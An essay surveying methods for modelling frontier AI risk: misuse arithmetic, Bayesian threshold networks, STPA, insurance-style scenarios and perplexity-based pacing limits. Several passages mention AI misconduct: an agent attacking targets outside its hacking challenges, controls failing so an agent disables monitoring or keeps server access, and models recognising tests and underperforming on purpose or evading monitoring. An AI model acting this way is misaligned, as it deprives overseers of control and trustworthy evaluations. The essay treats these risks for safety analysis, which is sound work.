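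Researchers who shared a worry paused their work, trusting that others would stop too and that the pause would end once they had agreed on rules. According to Vermeer, it helped that the community was small, agreed the risk was real, faced mostly technical questions, and had scientific bodies it trusted. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in advanced AI research, but developers promptly ignored it, including many who had signed it. Vermeer, writing a year later, saw no comparable agreement about the risks of AI.

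Gene editing in human embryos is a case where restraint failed. Scientists called for a pause in 2015, respected academies were involved, and the work required laboratories and patients that authorities could monitor. In 2018 a Chinese scientist nevertheless announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes. Other researchers knew about the project and did not stop it. Trusted institutions and physical controls were therefore not enough. This dispute involved more people, more money and deeper ethical disagreement than the one at Asilomar, and any of these differences might explain the failure.

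Almost everyone else kept to the limits, and a Chinese court sent the scientist to prison for three years. The breach affected a few children and perhaps their descendants. If the pause had covered a virus able to start a pandemic, a single breach could have caused the disaster the pause was meant to prevent.

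## Applying these methods to frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, now have legal duties to assess extreme risks, but the laws contain little guidance on how to do so. Researchers have proposed several methods, most of them adapted from nuclear engineering and terrorism analysis.

### Legal duties without a method

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission spent nine months drafting its safety chapter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Measure 3.3 of the Code, a developer must model each systemic risk using methods that are at least "state of the art". CSET, a research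 centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

The Code doesn't define "state of the art". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reported that there was still no consensus on what counts as state of the art. Leaving the term open lets the duty keep up with a young field, but a regulator who thinks a developer's risk model is poor has no agreed standard to hold the developer to.

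California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers catastrophic risks, which Jackson and colleagues summarise as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must assess these risks and publish the results along with their safeguards. The law therefore sets how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but not how likely it may be before a developer has to stop. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

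California may soon go further. On 7 December 2026 legislators introduced two more bills, AB 1 and SB 27. In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses both but thinks they need work, especially SB 27.

### A small misuse model

An invented example shows what a risk model of AI misuse has to contain. Suppose 100 groups would like to carry out a certain kind of attack. Each has a 10 per cent chance of trying in a given year, and an attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

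100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1

or one every ten years. Now suppose that an AI model doubles the chance that a group tries and triples the chance that an attempt succeeds:

100 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.6

The chance of at least one successful attack in a year rises from about 10 per cent to 45 per cent.

All three inputs are guesses. If each could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), which gives anything from 0.02 to 16 attacks a year. Independent errors partly cancel out, so they give a narrower range. If the errors are independent and lognormal, and the analyst is 90 per cent sure that each input is within a factor of 3, the 90 per cent range for the result is about 0.09 to 4. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software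 is probably also good at hiding it, so an expert who underestimates one ability is likely to underestimate the other.

The model is more useful for comparing safeguards. If better refusals cut the chance of success from 3 to 2 per cent, the expected number of attacks falls to 0.4. If identity checks bring the chance of trying back down to 10 per cent, it falls to 0.3. The identity checks are better whether there are 100 groups or 1,000. However, an adaptive adversary turned away by one developer would use another developer's model, and both figures assume that this doesn't happen.

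### From test scores to estimated harm

Most published attempts to estimate AI risk measure only what a model can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. In the misuse example, a high score on a hacking test might be a reason to raise the 1 per cent figure, but it would not measure how many groups there are or how much damage they would do.

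SaferAI, a French non-profit where Touzet and her colleagues mostly work, has also developed a method for estimating harm from test scores, and Jackson and colleagues describe how it works. Analysts divide a risk by type of attacker, target and means of attack, and pick representative scenarios. They break each scenario into how often somebody starts an attack, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much harm follows. They use past incidents to set a baseline for these figures without AI. Experts then use an AI model's results on chosen tests to estimate how much such a model would change each figure.

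Because the experts disagree, the analysts turn the answers for each step into a curve that shows how plausible each probability is. A computer draws a value from every curve, multiplies the values along the chain, and repeats this many times. The results give a range for the expected damage per year and show which steps hold attackers back the most, which are good places for safeguards.

SaferAI's team applied the method to cyberattacks, using two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. AI increased the estimated risk across the types of attack they studied, but for different reasons. Sometimes it made a step more likely to succeed, and sometimes it let an attacker make more attempts or enabled attacks by people who had lacked the skill.

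The weakest step is converting a test score into a real-world probability. Workshop participants broadly agreed that a test can show whether an ability exists, but not how often anyone will use it or with what result. Researchers can check one input directly with an "uplift study", in which they give some novices access to an AI model and compare their performance on a task with that of novices working without it. The 1 per cent and 3 per cent in the misuse example could come from such a study, at least for tasks that are safe to attempt. Historical baselines will get harder to find as attackers use AI without anyone recording it.

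Few experts understand both AI and a field such as bioweapons, so SaferAI has also tried asking language models to answer in place of experts. The models' answers can correlate well with those of human experts. But human experts disagree with each other, so a close match doesn't show that either group is right. Using an AI model to estimate the danger of AI models is also somewhat circular, particularly if the model may recognise what the questions are for.

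### Networks that trigger a decision

Jackson and colleagues proposed a different method earlier in 2026 for regulators to determine when a risk has crossed a threshold. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain factor to the factors it influences. Each factor has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of states of the factors that point to it. When new evidence arrives, they use Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities throughout the network.

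Here is an invented network with three factors. Analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model can carry out a dangerous step of a cyberattack. If it can, there is a 20 per cent chance of a major attack within a year, and if it can't, the chance is 2 per cent. The overall chance is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 7.4 per cent

The regulator has said that a developer must pause if the chance of a major attack reaches 10 per cent. A red team then gets the model to perform the step in a simulation. The analysts believe a capable model would do this 80 per cent of the time, and a model that couldn't perform the step for real would do it 10 per cent of the time. The result raises the chance that the model is capable to 77 per cent and the chance of a major attack to about 16 per cent, so the developer has to pause.

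If the analysts had thought an incapable model would pass the simulation half the time, the chance of a major attack would have risen only to 9.3 per cent, and the developer could have carried on. The decision would then have depended on a dispute about how realistic one test was, though everyone could have seen what the dispute was about.

Analysts can include defences in the network as separate factors, which makes it easier to represent the balance between attackers and defenders. But the probability tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no factor that depends on three other yes-or-no factors needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a basic network can't represent attackers and defenders continually responding to each other. To represent that, an analyst has to extend the method or draw a new network every time the situation changes.

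### Searching for hazards first

Both methods start from risks that somebody has already thought of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) tries to make the search for risks more systematic. A nuclear analyst can start from melting fuel and work backwards to the causes of an accident, but AI has no equivalent starting point.

The method starts by classifying the system's features under four headings: capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, affordances (what the system can reach and act on) and the areas of life it could affect. The analyst asks how each feature could contribute to harm, alone or with others. A system's strengths and weaknesses can both be dangerous. A medical model, for instance, could help somebody make a poison or recommend the wrong dose. The analyst then traces paths forward from the features to harms in society and backward from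 the harms to the features, writing down the assumptions behind each path.

The result is a report card that gives bands of risk instead of exact probabilities, which would imply too much precision when nobody has failure data. Bands are harder to use with a threshold, because two analysts could agree on the evidence and still place a risk on different sides of it. Jackson and colleagues call the method robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of them, so this is not an independent endorsement. The classification also only makes analysts check the categories it contains, so they can still miss a hazard that fits none of them.

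System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions instead of broken parts, is among the older techniques that Touzet and colleagues think could be adapted to AI. Suppose that a company lets an AI agent change the software on its own servers, and a person has to approve each change. One constraint might be that nobody may switch off the monitoring without a human knowing. An analyst would list the ways in which control could fail:

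- The reviewer does not reject a change that disables the monitoring.
- The reviewer approves a change before the tests have finished.
- A safety program stops the agent halfway through a repair, leaving the access controls half rewritten.
- The agent keeps its access to the servers after the job is done.

The next step is to ask how each could happen. Perhaps the reviewer sees only the agent's own summary of the change, or has to approve 200 changes in a morning. Neither problem involves a faulty component, so a fault tree could easily miss both. The analyst also doesn't need failure rates, which is a considerable advantage because few exist for frontier AI.

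STPA requires the analyst to draw the control structure first, but an agent may act outside it, as GPT-6 Astra did when it attacked targets that were not part of its hacking challenges. STPA can cover such behaviour only if the analyst thinks to include the connection the agent used.

### Stories for underwriters to price

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the main obstacle is that too few disasters have been imagined. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those nobody has thought of, and they want a routine for moving events from the third group into the second. Without one, analysts tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

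The approach is modelled on terrorism insurance. The US government sends insurers a detailed attack scenario and asks what it would cost them. One scenario described a kind of attack that had never happened: a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

For AI, the procedure would run as follows:

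1. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, including who does what and at which points somebody could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the event is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch real events and adjust their estimates.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a figure for that category of risk.
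5. It publishes the story and the figure, then writes another story and repeats the process.

The mathematics comes from insurance. If catastrophes of one kind arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each causes an average loss of ξ, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. A one-in-200-year event that costs $20 billion therefore has an expected loss of $100 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers and the underwriters to be independent of each other, because people who have spent weeks making a disaster convincing are badly placed to judge whether it will happen. Pricing could also calm fears by showing that an alarming scenario may depend on a long run of unlikely events.

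The insurance precedent supports only half of the proposal. As Carpenter and colleagues note, the government mainly asks insurers how much they would lose if the bomb went off, not how likely the bomb is. Insurers know what buildings in Atlanta are worth, but they have no comparable knowledge of how often an AI system will help somebody build a weapon.

Adding detail to a story makes its losses easier to estimate, but it also makes that exact story less likely. The chance of a bomb on that corner at eleven o'clock on a given Tuesday is practically zero, so the underwriters have to price a whole class of similar attacks. Somebody also has to make sure that two stories don't cover the same class, or the agency will count it twice. Publishing the stories is risky if they are good enough to give an attacker ideas. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop supported sharing general findings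 widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies.

### Problems that more modelling won't solve

The workshop paper concludes that many current AI risk models may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a few scenarios out of a vast number. People who developed three of these methods helped write the paper, so their doubts carry some weight. A lower bound can help a company choose between safeguards, but it can't show that a system is below a risk threshold, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

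Nobody can test the estimates against outcomes either. Researchers can compare flood models with records of floods, but the catastrophes in these models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The workshop suggested partial checks, such as testing single steps with uplift studies and seeing whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the figures. A stable ranking would not show that the model is accurate, however.

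Adding detail to a risk model may make it worse, because more of its inputs could be correlated. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that could be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several simple models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the total damage but all rank one safeguard above another, a company can act on that ranking. This is sensible provided the models don't all leave out the same important factor, which may well happen if the people who build them attend the same workshops.

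They also want separate organisations to build and audit the models, and legal protection for anyone who reports a danger before there is a remedy. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers do the modelling, independent experts check it, and regulators compare the results with a level of risk that society has chosen in advance, though society has not yet chosen one.

In April 2026, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues reviewed the wider risk management process in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They separate problems where experts lack a consensus, problems where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and problems where everyone agrees what to do but companies don't do it. Research can only help with some of these. For example, methods for anticipating misuse are immature, but the review also found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways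 people could misuse their systems, which they could start doing immediately.

### How companies' own frameworks score

Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks that describe which capabilities would lead them to add safeguards or hold back a model. In December 2025 SaferAI scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

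The companies generally did not state an acceptable level of risk as a number, say what capabilities would make them pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks. SaferAI promotes quantitative risk modelling, so its criteria reward companies that do it. The scores also measure only what companies have written, so a careless company with a well-written framework could score higher than a careful company with a vague one. These objections apply less to the 52 per cent figure, which is based only on practices that at least one company had already adopted.

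Jackson and colleagues illustrate the practical consequences of vague wording with thresholds based on whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to somebody making a biological weapon. Tripling the chance of success would surely count, but that could mean a rise from only 1 in a million to 3 in a million. A framework without numbers gives the company no way to tell whether the increase is that small or much larger.

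### What AI shares with airliners

AI meets some of the conditions that let aviation learn from experience. People use the same model for an enormous number of tasks, so even rare failures soon appear. If a model handles 100 million requests a day, a fault that affects one request in 10 million will occur about ten times a day. Most small failures are harmless and quick to reproduce, and a developer can often correct the model within days. Near-miss reporting should therefore work well for AI. Participants in the workshop suggested copying NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people report mistakes to someone other than their regulator.

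Stable design is the condition that AI most obviously lacks. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested complied with almost all the dangerous biology requests that earlier models had refused, so the earlier models' good record would not have predicted its behaviour. Aviation engineers can also explain what a changed part does, but Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers grow a model from data and computing power and have no complete blueprint of how it works, so they can't easily say which old lessons still apply.

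AI failures are also hard to bound, whereas engineers know roughly how a reactor can do terrible damage. Jackson and colleagues argue that probabilistic risk assessment requires specifying the failures in advance, and that this can't be done for general-purpose systems working in open-ended surroundings. A further problem, which airliners have in a milder form, is that every copy of a model shares its flaws, so backups made from the same model would not fail independently.

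These conditions hold for only some uses of AI. A model that sorts insurance claims has a narrow job, and people can correct its mistakes. A company that kept the model unchanged and logged its errors could learn from them in much the same way as an airline does. But it would learn little about whether the same model would help someone release a virus.

Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They want research into AI systems whose safety can be proved, so that AI can have such guarantees too. Until such systems exist, AI regulators have to rely more heavily on probabilities than the nuclear industry does, and they have much worse data.

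### Limits on something easier to measure

Nobody can measure the risk itself, so lawmakers and companies set limits on a proxy that is easier to measure and is supposed to rise and fall with the risk. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later rounds of training. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than this in a single training run, sometimes far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some of these models advanced the frontier. A threshold set in 2025 to cover the most advanced systems could therefore miss some of them a year later.

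Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a better proxy. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word or word fragment that actually came next, then over N of them

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross each limit until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4.

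Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says the measure has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reveals changes of pace. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the figures OpenAI published for 13 models and found that the logarithm of perplexity had been falling by about 0.022 a year, but since February 2026 has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times faster.

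However, the figures describe only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from later training.

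Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the same objection on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own curve in return, but argued that the measure has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The figures for OpenAI's older models illustrate the first. Lorica gives the figures for GPT-4o and o3, and a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives the rest.

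| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable of the two.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could game the limit by making a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z assigns zero probability to every word containing it. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity is infinite and it would pass any limit, even if it were otherwise highly capable. An auditor would spot that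 trick but might miss a subtler one, or be unable to say whether an unusual training method counted as a trick.

The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. So the limit could restrict pretraining, which is only a proxy for risk, while increasing the risk itself.

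In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much a limit on pretraining would slow progress. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable models, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75 per cent. If leading companies' private models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a limit. The real delay could be shorter, because companies would probably put more effort into later training. They would also go on discovering better pretraining methods that they weren't allowed to use, so a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly.

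American nuclear regulators use core damage as a proxy for deaths among people living near a plant, but their staff worked out how the two are connected and wrote down their assumptions so that others could criticise them. Nobody has done this for perplexity. The weaknesses Pachocki himself lists include perplexity's distance from practical safety tests and the difficulty of comparing companies.

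Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think AI progress should slow down now, so a limit that delays progress is useful to them even if they don't know which perplexity is dangerous. Someone who doubts that the benefits of a general slowdown outweigh its drawbacks has much less reason to accept a limit that can stop the weaker of two models.

Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are more directly related to the danger, and a company would find it harder to game all of them at once. But a model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose when its capability or ability to evade monitoring is measured. Perplexity is less vulnerable to this because it is calculated from the raw model's predictions, before the later training.
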